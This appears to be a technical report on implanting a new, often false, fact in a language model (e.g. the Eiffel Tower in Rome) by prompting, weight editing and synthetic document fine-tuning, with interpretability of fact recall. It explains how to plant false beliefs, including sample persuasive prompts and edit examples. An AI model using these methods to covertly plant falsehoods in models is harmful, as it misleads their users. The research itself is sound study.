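# Changing what a language model believes by prompting, direct weight editing or fine-tuning, and what each does inside the model

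## What it means to change a model's belief, and how a model recalls a fact

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training stores many facts in the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes. Given "The Eiffel Tower is located in", a well-trained model continues with "Paris". Researchers write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, here (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). Changing the fact means replacing the object. Replacing Paris with Rome is a good test case because ordinary training text gives the model no reason to put the tower there.

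The quickest way to change a model's belief is to write the new fact into the input, which is called prompting or in-context editing. If someone types "Engineers moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome last year" before asking where the tower is, a model that follows the passage answers "Rome". Prompting doesn't change the weights, so the effect lasts only while the sentence is in the input.

Direct editing computes a small change to the model's weights, aimed at one fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a well-known method of this kind, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which alters one matrix in one layer. In a demonstration on the paper's project page, a small weight change makes GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome across very different contexts.

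Fine-tuning resumes training on text that states or presupposes the new fact. After each batch, an optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to make the words in that batch more probable. The text might be one sentence repeated many times, or many machine-written guidebook entries, news items and school essays in which the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome. The second approach is called synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). With either kind of text, nobody has to decide beforehand which weights hold the fact.

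### What counts as a belief

All of these routes can make a model output "Rome", but whether it then believes that the tower is in Rome depends on what belief means. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) borrows a definition from Schwitzgebel, in which a model believes P if it consistently outputs P, or text with similar content, when asked directly. This definition is easy to apply, but a model can satisfy it by rote. This report therefore uses a stricter one, under which a model believes a statement if it is disposed to answer, reason and act as if the statement were true. Neither definition implies anything about consciousness.

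If a model says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome when completing a sentence, but tells a tourist at the Colosseum to fly to France to see it, one output has changed without a change in belief. Meng and colleagues saw something close to this when they tried to make GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, treat the physicist Pierre Curie as someone who worked in medicine. After they fine-tuned it under a tight limit on how far the weights could move, the model placed Curie in medicine or physics depending on how they worded the prompt.

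Questions that require reasoning are a harder test, but failures on them are difficult to interpret. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) tested Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B on questions that chain two facts, such as who chairs the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models got between 47 and 69 per cent right. Even when a model could recall each fact separately, the neurons tied to those facts were 8 to 13 per cent less active when one question combined them. So if an altered model fails to draw a consequence from the tower's new address, the alteration may not be the cause, since models also fail this way on facts they learned in the ordinary way. A fair test would compare the model's answers about the altered fact with its answers about an unaltered fact of the same kind.

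Is there one thing behind a model's scattered answers that deserves the name of belief? Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned that into a prediction problem. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains (screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasts of social-science experiments) and asked 16 differently framed questions about each case, some requesting a probability and others a decision or a bet. From part of the answers they inferred a single number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, and used it to predict the remaining answers. For a yes-or-no decision j, the rule was

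logit Pr(yes on j) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), with β_j > 0,

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The positive slope means that a stronger belief always makes the matching action more likely. For the most capable models, the predictions put outcomes in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Less capable models did a good deal worse, which is awkward, because most of what anyone knows about belief change inside a network comes from fairly small open models. On the other hand, these were uncertain cases, and the location of a famous monument may well behave more tidily.

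Smolin and Wilder also distinguish the belief of a model (its weights) from the belief of an instance (the weights together with a particular text in the context window). They had two models, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. Differences in the preceding reasoning accounted for roughly half of the variation in answers within a case. In these terms, a prompt changes what one instance believes. An edit or a fine-tuning run changes the starting point of every later instance, though a prompt can still change what any of those instances believes.

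Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs and propose looking for an internal representation of truth. They give four standards for it, each a matter of degree. The representation should be accurate on questions we expect the model to get right, coherent under negation and rephrasing, uniform across subject matters, and used by the model in producing its output. A model with an implanted falsehood can still meet the accuracy standard, which concerns the representation's overall accuracy rather than every belief.

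Smolin and Wilder's later results weaken the objection that behaviour is too little evidence for judging what a model believes, at least for strong models. But behaviour cannot show whether the weights still encode "Paris" after a model has learned to answer "Rome", so answering that question requires examining the network's internals.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. Text enters as a row of tokens, each with its own position. If words count as tokens, for simplicity, "The Eiffel Tower is located in" has six positions, with "Tower" in the third and "in" in the sixth. Every position carries a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts out as a fixed embedding of the token. The network then works through its layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL and 28 in GPT-J, and each layer adds two terms to the vector:

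new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

This running sum is the residual stream. A layer cannot overwrite it, so a later layer can remove what an earlier one added only by adding its negative.

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Each layer contains many attention heads. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, uses them to sum the vectors at those positions, multiplies the sum by its own matrices and adds the result to the vector at the current position. Information therefore flows only forward, so the vector at "Tower" can contain information from "Eiffel" but not from "located", which comes later.

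An MLP layer works on a single position at a time. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function σ, and multiplies by another:

MLP output = W_out · σ(W_in · x).

The first matrix detects patterns, and the second determines what to add when a pattern is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an idealised case in which one neuron responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and a single large weight, which stores the fact, connects it to an "in San Francisco" feature in the output. Real models are unlikely to store a fact in a single weight, because they represent far more features than they have neurons and spread each feature over many neurons. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes this arrangement, called superposition.

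The model predicts the next token using only the final position's vector after the last layer, so any information about the tower must reach that position, the sixth, by then. A matrix converts this vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token, and the softmax function makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to its logit. If the logit for "Paris" is 2 higher than the logit for "Rome", "Paris" is about 7.4 times as likely.

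### From "Tower" to "Paris"

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J recall facts. It uses about 1,200 factual prompts per model that the model already completed correctly, and describes recall in three steps.

Enrichment comes first, at the last token of the subject, here "Tower". The MLP layers add many associations at that position, which for the tower would include iron, Gustave, France and Paris. They cannot retrieve only the location, because the words "is located in" come after "Tower" and have no influence there. Geva and colleagues measured this enrichment by converting the vector at the last subject token into a ranking of vocabulary tokens and checking the top 50 against words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share that matched rose through the layers to nearly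 half. It fell by about 88 per cent when they set the MLP outputs at that position to zero across ten early layers of GPT-2 XL, and by less than 30 per cent when they did the same to the attention outputs.

Meanwhile, information about the relation moves to the last token. The vector at "in" collects information from "is located" and comes to represent something like "the answer is a place". Geva and colleagues cut the attention links from the last position to all non-subject tokens, over a window of neighbouring layers, and the probability of the correct answer dropped by 35 to 45 per cent. The drop was largest at layers earlier than those where links to the subject mattered, whether the subject or the relation came first in the sentence.

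In the upper layers, attention heads at "in" extract the requested attribute from the enriched vector at "Tower". Cutting the links between these positions lowered the probability of the correct answer by as much as 60 per cent. For 68 per cent of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, the attention output of at least one layer already had the model's final answer as its top token. The heads have to select that answer from many candidates, because it ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector. Some of the knowledge is also stored in the heads. In 30 per cent of extraction events in GPT-2 XL, and 39 per cent in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose parameters themselves linked the subject to the attribute.

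Almost a third of the prompts therefore showed no such extraction by attention, and the sample excluded every fact the models got wrong. The three steps describe how these two models usually recall a fact, but not every recalled fact has to go through them.

### Several contributions to one answer

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) examined individual heads, mainly in the open model Pythia-2.8b, and found that recall is less tidy than the lookup suggested so far, in which the relation selects one item from the subject's bundle. On prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", four sorts of component write to the last position, and each raises the correct answer's logit.

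Subject heads attend to "Eiffel Tower" and promote words associated with it, largely regardless of the question. For example, one such head promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for his country. Relation heads attend to "in the country of" and promote countries in general, including Pakistan and Sudan. Mixed heads do both, and MLP layers at the last position also promote countries in general. Most of these contributions would not produce the right answer on their own, but "France" is both associated with the tower and a country, so it receives contributions from all of these components and gets the highest total.

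Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a test for divisibility by 6. One circuit adds 1 for numbers divisible by 2, another adds 1 for numbers divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is above zero only for multiples of 6, even though no circuit checks for divisibility by 6 directly. Their explanation of why training would favour such sums is speculative, and they used a small dataset that they wrote by hand.

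For anyone who wants to change a fact, the addition is the important part. Suppose the contributions to the next-token logits after "The Eiffel Tower is located in" look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Contribution | "Paris" | "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 2 |
| Mixed heads | 2 | 1 |
| MLP layers at the last token | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 4 |

Silencing the subject heads lowers "Paris" to 5, but it is still the answer. An edit that adds 5 to "Rome" makes "Rome" the answer by 9 to 8, but leaves every contribution to "Paris" unchanged. If a different wording of the question triggers only half of that addition, "Paris" is the answer again, by 8 to 6.5. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the old fact is gone, and it is also weak evidence of intervening in the wrong place if the answer stays the same.

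The pathway also runs in only one direction. It starts from a representation of the tower and makes a city more likely as the answer, so altering it does not necessarily affect the answer to "Which famous iron tower stands in Paris?" Chughtai and colleagues offer this one-way structure as a partial explanation of the reversal curse, the tendency of models trained on "A is B" to fail on "B is A".

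### Four tools for looking inside

Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero, and measures the effect on the output. Geva and colleagues' experiments with MLP outputs and attention links were ablations. For the tower, one might zero the early MLP outputs at "Tower" and see whether "Paris" becomes less probable. The evidence is causal because the experimenter intervenes, and a control makes it more convincing. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* reports that zeroing the neurons tied to both facts in a two-hop question made 77 per cent of Mistral-7B's correct answers wrong, compared with 9 per cent when the same number of random neurons were zeroed. In LLaMA2-7B the gap was smaller, at 64 per cent compared with 26 per cent. A large drop shows that the model was relying on the component, but a small drop is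 ambiguous because redundant components or self-repair, in which other components change their contribution to cover the loss, can hide what the component normally does.

Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another. In the version that Meng and colleagues developed, one runs the sentence normally and records every vector. Then one runs it with random noise on the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower", so that "Paris" becomes less likely. In a third run the noise stays, but one recorded vector goes back into place. The effect of that vector is

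P("Paris", noise, vector restored) − P("Paris", noise).

Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the correct answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at the last subject token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Patching is also causal, and it shows which vectors carry enough information to restore the answer. Meng and colleagues call their version causal tracing and used it to choose where to edit. That choice requires a further inference, because the fact a vector carries may come from weights in several earlier layers.

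The logit lens, by contrast, reads a model's activations without changing them. It takes a vector from a middle layer and applies the matrix that normally converts only the final vector into logits. At the last token of "Iron Man" in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues found "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark" among the top tokens. One could look for "Paris" and "Rome" at "Tower" in the same way. This evidence is correlational, since it shows that the information can be read from the vector at that point but not whether later layers use it. The reading is also approximate, especially in early layers. A related method, direct logit attribution, applies the same conversion to the output of one head or MLP layer. Chughtai and colleagues used it to sort their heads. It measures what a component adds directly to the logits but misses any effect the component has through later components.

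A linear probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors. A researcher feeds the model many true and false statements, records a vector x for each, and fits weights w and an offset b so that w · x + b is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The probe can then score "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" before and after a change to the model. The score can flip without the model's belief changing, because the probe may have learned some other feature that coincides with truth in its training data. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes whose accuracy was above 80 per cent on common facts but fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when the data contained negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Even a probe without that defect gives only correlational evidence. Causal evidence requires shifting the vector along w and checking whether the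 model's answers shift with it.

Causal tools sometimes give conflicting results. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran several of them on 17 models, using 100 facts the models had answered correctly. Early MLP layers dominated in GPT models and most LLaMA models, as earlier work would predict. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, patching pointed to early attention at the last subject token. Yet holding the most important attention layer in its noisy state reduced the restored effect by only 8 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the corresponding MLP layer. Zeroing attention outputs over five consecutive layers, however, markedly reduced subject-related output. Choe and colleagues conclude that information had bypassed the single blocked layer, and that Qwen models keep much of their factual knowledge in early attention. The 84 per cent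 reduction suggests that the MLP layers also matter in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, and patching in other Qwen models implicated both. The cause of the difference between families remains unclear, so it would be wise to trace a Qwen model before editing it on the basis of GPT-2 results.

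## Specifying the change and choosing a route

Anyone who wants a model to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome should first write down how the changed model ought to answer. Otherwise it is too easy to count whatever the model does afterwards as a success. This specification should include the target answer, other wordings of the same question, the consequences that should follow from the new belief, and the answers that must not change.

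The usual formal definition leaves out the consequences. Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues (2025), in *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs*, a survey of editing methods, describe an edit as an input x_e with a desired output y_e, and sort inputs into two sets. The edit scope I holds x_e and its paraphrases, and the out-of-scope set O holds all other inputs. If f is the original model and f_e the edited one, a perfect edit satisfies

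f_e(x) = y_e for every x in I, and f_e(x) = f(x) for every x in O.

After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the answer to "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?" should be "Italy". That is neither the new object ("Rome") nor the original model's output ("France"), so the question fits neither condition. The specification therefore needs a separate entry for each consequence, with its own answer.

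Those entries are hard to fill in for the tower because "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" doesn't specify whether engineers moved it there or it always stood there.

| Question | If it moved to Rome last year | If it was always in Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Target: The Eiffel Tower is located in … | Rome | Rome |
| Paraphrase: Which city do I visit to climb the Eiffel Tower? | Rome | Rome |
| Consequence: Which country is it in? | Italy | Italy |
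| Consequence: Where did it stand in 1950? | Paris | Rome |
| Consequence: Which tower did Paris build for the 1889 World's Fair? | The Eiffel Tower | Unclear |
| Consequence: What stands on its Paris site today? | Unclear | Unclear |
| Must stay: Where is the Louvre? | Paris | Paris |
| Must stay: Where is the Colosseum? | Rome | Rome |

The correct answer to the 1950 question depends on whether the edit means that the tower moved to Rome or that it was always there. Salehoof and colleagues describe METO, a method that optimises the old and new facts together, and their evaluation separately scores whether the model keeps the old fact as history. A high score is what the editor wants if the tower moved, but it would mean that the edit had failed if the tower was always in Rome.

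### Why one sentence is not enough

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that this difficulty runs through the whole field. The stated goal of model editing is for a model to take in a new fact and remain consistent. Philosophers call this problem belief revision and have not solved it. Under the classical theory, known as AGM after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, an agent who meets a contradiction should give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power, but there is no agreed standard for identifying them. Hase and colleagues take Bayesian theories, which replace all-or-nothing belief with probabilities, as the best available standard, but they still list 12 open problems.

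Several problems with specifying a change concern what the model should believe afterwards. Suppose a reliable source says that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed picking the possible world most similar to the actual one, but similarity is often hard to judge. The same problem arises if the model is to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Moving several thousand tonnes of iron across the Alps would change recent history a great deal, while a tower that was always in Rome would change less engineering but far more of the nineteenth century.

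The right conclusion also depends on what the model already believes. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox. Seeing a green apple is very slight evidence that all ravens are black, because it is one more non-black thing that is not a raven. The strength of that evidence depends on how many unseen objects one thinks the world contains. If the apple was the last unseen object and every raven so far was black, seeing it proves that all ravens are black. Two rational agents can therefore draw different conclusions from the same observation, so an odd answer from an edited model may come from its background beliefs rather than a bad edit. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing work that checked for this.

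An edit request also lacks context. A typical item from the editing datasets, "The Space Needle is in London", comes with no speaker, source or supporting evidence. A person would want to know who said so, and might reasonably refuse to believe it. Developers also want models to reject some false claims from users, yet a deliberate edit is supposed to take hold however absurd it is. Whoever specifies an edit should therefore state whether the model must keep its new belief when a user disputes it.

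Some consequences of an edit are uncertain even to experts. If a model learns that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, it should revise the probability that the species is venomous, but specialists could disagree about the figure. Once the editor has chosen a figure, the model can express it in two ways. It can give "Rome" an 80 per cent probability of being the next word, or it can give a probability near 100 per cent to the sentence "Rome, I am 80 per cent sure". An edit that changes one may not change the other.

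The most basic objection is that a language model may not have the kind of beliefs that can be revised. A model trained on text by millions of authors may be simulating whichever author suits the context, in which case it is unclear whose belief an edit changes. Training on fixed text also does little to teach a model how to revise beliefs, so a few gradient steps on "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" may not cause anything like revision. As some evidence to the contrary, Hase and colleagues mention that models sometimes learn more from training sources that have proved reliable. They also think that training a chatbot to be truthful may give it beliefs of its own.

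This last objection matters less here, where belief means only a disposition to behave in certain ways. But it still makes failures hard to diagnose, because when an expected consequence of the change doesn't appear, the cause may be the editing method, the limits of the model's general ability to stay consistent, or the model's imitation of its training text.

### A test against a Bayesian standard

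Hase and colleagues built an artificial dataset so that they would know the right answers. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and paired up ten relations so that one property made another likely. For example, where someone studied influenced their occupation. They wrote the facts out as a corpus of 204 million tokens, with some deliberate noise, and trained an 83-million-parameter transformer on it from scratch. The model memorised more than 90 per cent of the facts.

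Next to it they fitted a Bayesian model, which estimates the probability of each fact by counting sentences in the corpus. For a dependent property such as occupation, it averages over the places where the person might have studied:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) · P(school), summed over schools.

One of their edits changed the school Grace Stone Coates attended. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 per cent of people from her old school become politicians, compared with 70 per cent from the new one. If the Bayesian model initially gives the old school a probability of 90 per cent and the new one 10 per cent, the probability that she is a politician is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.16. Once the model is 95 per cent sure of the new school, that probability rises to 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.67. In the actual test, her most likely occupation changed from Hollywood producer to politician.

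The researchers edited the transformer with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to a weight matrix and leaves the original weights unchanged. They used a rank-one addition, the smallest possible, to the second matrix of the MLP layers and took 40 gradient steps per edit. They describe this as extremely similar to ROME. For the Bayesian model, they treated each edit as just enough new evidence to make the new fact at least 95 per cent probable.

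The table gives the share of answers that matched the Bayesian model's, across 5,000 test cases and in the subset where the dependent answer should have changed.

| Fact tested | All edits, before → after | Dependent answer should change, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 0.96 → 1.00 | 0.90 → 1.00 |
| Dependent fact about the same subject | 0.93 → 0.76 | 0.97 → 0.01 |
| Same relation, another subject | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.91 → 0.90 |

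The edit always worked on the sentence it targeted and barely disturbed other subjects, but the dependent fact almost never changed with it. Accuracy on the dependent fact fell from 0.97 to 0.01, probably because the correct answer had changed and the model kept giving the old one, rather than because the edit damaged the model. Consistent with this, when the researchers used edits to repair facts that the model had failed to learn in training, the dependent answers stayed 97 per cent correct.

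The edits didn't carry over to restatements of the fact either. After the edit, the model completed the sentence about Coates with her new school but still didn't rate that sentence as true. Across all edits, the average gap between the probability of the completion and the probability that the sentence was rated true grew from 0.40 to 0.52. But the gap was already large before editing, and the model seems never to have learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean.

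It is uncertain how far this result carries over to large models, and Hase and colleagues say that a larger model might do better. The Bayesian model also had an advantage because the researchers told it which properties depend on which. A transformer that had only memorised each person's occupation would fail this test under any editing method. The experiment does show that an edited model can score perfectly on the target sentence and on unrelated subjects while failing almost totally on the edit's consequences. Researchers had already found failures of this kind in pretrained models, using earlier benchmarks for ripple effects, the changes in other facts that should follow from an edit.

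Larger models, by contrast, have trouble leaving other beliefs alone. *AGM-Bench* tested seven models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on 2,400 synthetic reasoning scenarios. The models usually accepted the new information and avoided contradictions, but they also changed more than necessary and dropped beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. Over repeated revisions, they sometimes kept information that had been withdrawn. The list of answers that must stay the same is therefore worth writing even for a capable model.

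### Describing a world in place of a sentence

An editor can remove much of the ambiguity by deciding what happened. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) starts every change from a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the new fact is true. It includes background, supporting reasons and likely implications. If the new fact is that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, for example, the universe context can specify whether a year on Earth still lasts as long.

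For the tower, it might say that France sold the structure to Italy, that engineers took it apart and shipped it by sea, that it reopened near the Tiber last spring, and that a park now covers the old site in Paris. That fills in the "Unclear" entry for the Paris site and settles the answer for 1950. It also supplies some of the context that "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" lacks, and so makes the claim more credible.

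The same description can serve as a guide for grading the edited model's answers. Slocum and colleagues give a judge model the false description, a matching true one and the edited model's answer, and ask it which description the answer fits. The judge can also call the answer ambiguous, an option it needs because many sensible answers about the tower don't depend on where it is.

No description covers everything. This one leaves open what happened to hotel prices around the old site, and adding detail would raise new questions. It also doesn't show what the model believed beforehand, or whether the model can revise beliefs coherently at all. But someone making a real change usually has a purpose, and that purpose determines which consequences they need to specify.

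### How plausible the new fact is

Slocum and colleagues sort their 24 test facts into four classes that roughly track how hard each fact is to implant.

- After the knowledge cutoff: "Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in Jan 2025." The event postdates the model's training data, so nothing in that data contradicts it.
- Before the knowledge cutoff: the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. This conflicts with reports the model saw in training but not with its general picture of the world.
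- Subtle: Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. It sounds like something from a science magazine, and seeing that it is false takes some technical knowledge.
- Egregious: gravity follows an inverse cube law. This contradicts basic science, and other facts in the class contradict basic history or geography.

The claim that the Eiffel Tower was always in Rome belongs with the egregious facts, close to the invented third main island of New Zealand. The claim that it moved there after the model's training ended is harder to classify. Such a move is far-fetched, but no training text contradicts it, and older statements that put the tower in Paris remain true as history. Choosing between the two claims can therefore change both how hard the fact is to implant and what follows from it.

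The classes are rules of thumb, and an editor can measure plausibility more directly. Slocum and colleagues gave the unaltered model multiple-choice questions and recorded the log probability it assigned to the false option. Across the 24 facts, that log probability predicted how well SDF would work, with r² near 0.6 on most measures. The model's own ratings of each fact's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted this less well. The editor also needs to test the unaltered model as a baseline, because it may already favour a plausible falsehood about events after its cutoff.

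Most editing tests, including the tower example, replace a true fact with a false one. Hase and colleagues point out that success on these tests is weak evidence that a method can correct a model's mistakes, and that earlier work found it easier to insert false facts than to fix errors.

### What each route requires

Practical constraints often rule out a route before its effectiveness comes into question.

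| | Prompting | Direct editing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | None | Full access to read and change them, plus internal activations | Full access, or a provider's fine-tuning service |
| Data | From one sentence to a few pages | A short subject–object statement for each fact; AlphaEdit also needs general text | From a few sentences to tens of thousands of documents |
| Compute | No training, but the model processes the added text with every request | A short optimisation per edit, plus preparation for each model | A training run, plus the cost of generating documents |
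| Number of facts | As many as fit in the input, or more if a retrieval system selects them | One for ROME, thousands for MEMIT | One or many; SDF needs a set of documents for each |
| Lifetime | As long as the text stays in the input | As long as the edited weights are in use | As long as the trained weights are in use |
| Undoing it | Delete the text | Restore the old weights or subtract the saved change | Remove the adapter if it is still separate, otherwise restore the old weights |

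Slocum and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3.3 70B show how much material each method used for one fact. For prompting, they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and kept the one that worked best. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which uses activations from 20,000 Wikipedia samples to avoid disturbing other knowledge. For fine-tuning, they generated 40,000 documents, about 20 million tokens, for roughly $80 and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web documents. The model usually began to favor the false fact after between 2,000 and 10,000 of the generated documents, so fewer documents may be enough for a plausible fact.

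Direct editing restricts the form of the specification too. AlphaEdit takes a fact about a subject and replaces its object, for example changing "Paris" to "Rome" in "The capital of France is Paris". A universe context isn't in that form, so Slocum and colleagues broke it into single-sentence claims and had a model rewrite each one. Short claims worked best, but "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" is too short because it leaves out which amendment passed. Adding the missing words makes the internal representation of the subject noisier.

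People without access to a model's weights can usually only prompt it, but some providers sell fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues used such a service to implant facts in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The service did not offer further training on plain documents, so they trained on invented conversations between a user and an assistant.

A few methods share features of more than one column. Salehoof and colleagues describe systems that leave the original weights frozen and add a separate part, such as SERAC, which stores edits in an external memory and uses a classifier to detect when one applies. The change persists across prompts, and removing the added part undoes it.

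## Changing the answer through the prompt

The simplest form of prompting is to put one sentence before the question, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Rome." Zheng, Li and colleagues tested this on GPT-J in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (2023). They used 2,000 requests from CounterFact, a dataset of requests to replace the true object of a fact with a false one, such as Paris with Rome. With the sentence added, GPT-J gave the false object a higher probability than the true one on 99.7 per cent of the edited prompts and 91 per cent of paraphrases.

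A measure that compares only the answer in the prompt with the memorised one misses cases where the model gives neither. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) had models write out their answers to prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Pythia-1.4b gave the city in the prompt in 26 per cent of its answers and the memorised capital in 43 per cent. The rest contained neither.

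Repeating or elaborating a false claim in the prompt can make a model more likely to answer with it. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the capitals experiment on 31 open models. When the prompt stated the false capital twice, every Pythia model preferred it on 85 to 97 per cent of prompts. Replacing the sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the same claim raised the share of answers that matched the prompt in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points, though one model gained only 1.

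### A persuasive system prompt

Someone who runs a chat model can make a longer case in the system prompt. For the tower, the prompt might include the story of the sale to Italy, followed by the instruction "Older sources place the tower in Paris. Treat them as out of date." It is worth trying several versions, as Slocum and colleagues did, because nobody can reliably predict which wording will work.

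Telling the model which source to use may matter more than the story it is given. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five recent chat models a false sentence and told them to answer only from the document. The models gave the false answer essentially every time. Older models are less dependable. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, found that an instruction to rely on the context raised LLaMA2-7B's use of a false capital from 54 to 97 per cent. But when they had GPT-3.5 rewrite the one-line claim as a document, LLaMA2-7B followed it only 4 per cent of the time, and the instruction didn't help. Fouilhé and colleagues, who did not test LLaMA2, found instead that fluent passages helped in all their models. A longer story is therefore worth testing against the plain sentence before anyone relies on it.

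### Showing the model when the fact applies

A bare false statement in the prompt also changes answers that should stay the same. Zheng and colleagues tested this with questions about other subjects that shared the old object. For the Eiffel Tower, whose old object is Paris, these would include the Louvre. GPT-J rated the correct object more likely than the false one on 83 per cent of these questions without the false statement, but on only 38 per cent with it.

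Their remedy, in-context knowledge editing (IKE), puts worked examples before the new fact. Each example gives an invented change, a prompt and the right completion. A "copy" example repeats the changed sentence, an "update" example rewords it, and a "retain" example asks about something the change doesn't affect. A short version for the tower could look like this:

> New Fact: The Brandenburg Gate is located in Oslo. Prompt: The Brandenburg Gate is located in Oslo.
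>
> New Fact: Big Ben is located in Cairo. Prompt: To hear Big Ben strike, you must travel to Cairo.
>
> New Fact: The Statue of Liberty is located in Lima. Prompt: The Empire State Building is located in New York.
>
> New Fact: The Eiffel Tower is located in Rome. Prompt: To climb the Eiffel Tower, you must travel to

The model should continue with "Rome". If the last prompt is "The Louvre is located in", it should continue with "Paris", as the third example suggests.

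The full method uses 32 examples where the model's input length allows, with copy, update and retain examples in a ratio of 1:3:4. A sentence encoder turns the new fact and a stock of past edits into vectors, and the program selects the past edits closest to the new fact, placing the most similar ones last. Choosing examples at random lowered the score on unrelated questions from 77 to 45, but shuffling their order made little difference.

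The first two columns of the table show the percentage of GPT-J's answers that correctly favoured the new object, and the third shows the percentage that correctly favoured the original one.

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.2 | 15.9 | 83.2 |
| Bare statement | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 |
| IKE, 32 examples | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| IKE without update examples | 100 | 73.8 | 83.4 |
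| IKE without retain examples | 100 | 99.8 | 11.5 |
| ROME | 100 | 99.6 | 78.5 |

Without retain examples, IKE does worse on unrelated questions than stating the new fact alone, because the model learns from 32 demonstrations to give the new object whatever the question. With all three kinds of example, IKE comes close to ROME on GPT-J. It also improves with model size, scoring 98.8 on paraphrases and 85.1 on unrelated questions in OPT-175B.

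The examples and the test questions came from the same dataset and had the same format, which must have helped. In a harder trial of 100 cases, Zheng and colleagues replaced the one-line fact with altered Wikipedia text. IKE scored 75 on the target prompts and 73 on unrelated ones, compared with 65 and 64 for the altered text alone.

A prompted fact can also affect related text. When told that Lyon's twin city is Manila, GPT-J wrote that people there speak the language of the Philippines. This is one of a handful of published examples, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

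IKE also suits facts that change over time, such as the location of a tower that moved, because the prompt can include both the old and new facts with their dates. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-J a series of dated facts, such as successive presidents, and then asked about the earliest. With IKE, the earliest answer kept 88 per cent of the probability it had just after it was inserted, compared with 0.08 per cent after the same series of edits with ROME.

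### Retrieving the fact only when it matters

Thirty-two examples per fact soon fill the prompt, so Zheng and colleagues suggest storing the edits outside the model and looking them up for each question. A program compares the question with the stored facts and adds a fact and its examples to the prompt only if the fact is relevant. If the lookup works, the prompt for a question about the Louvre won't contain the false statement.

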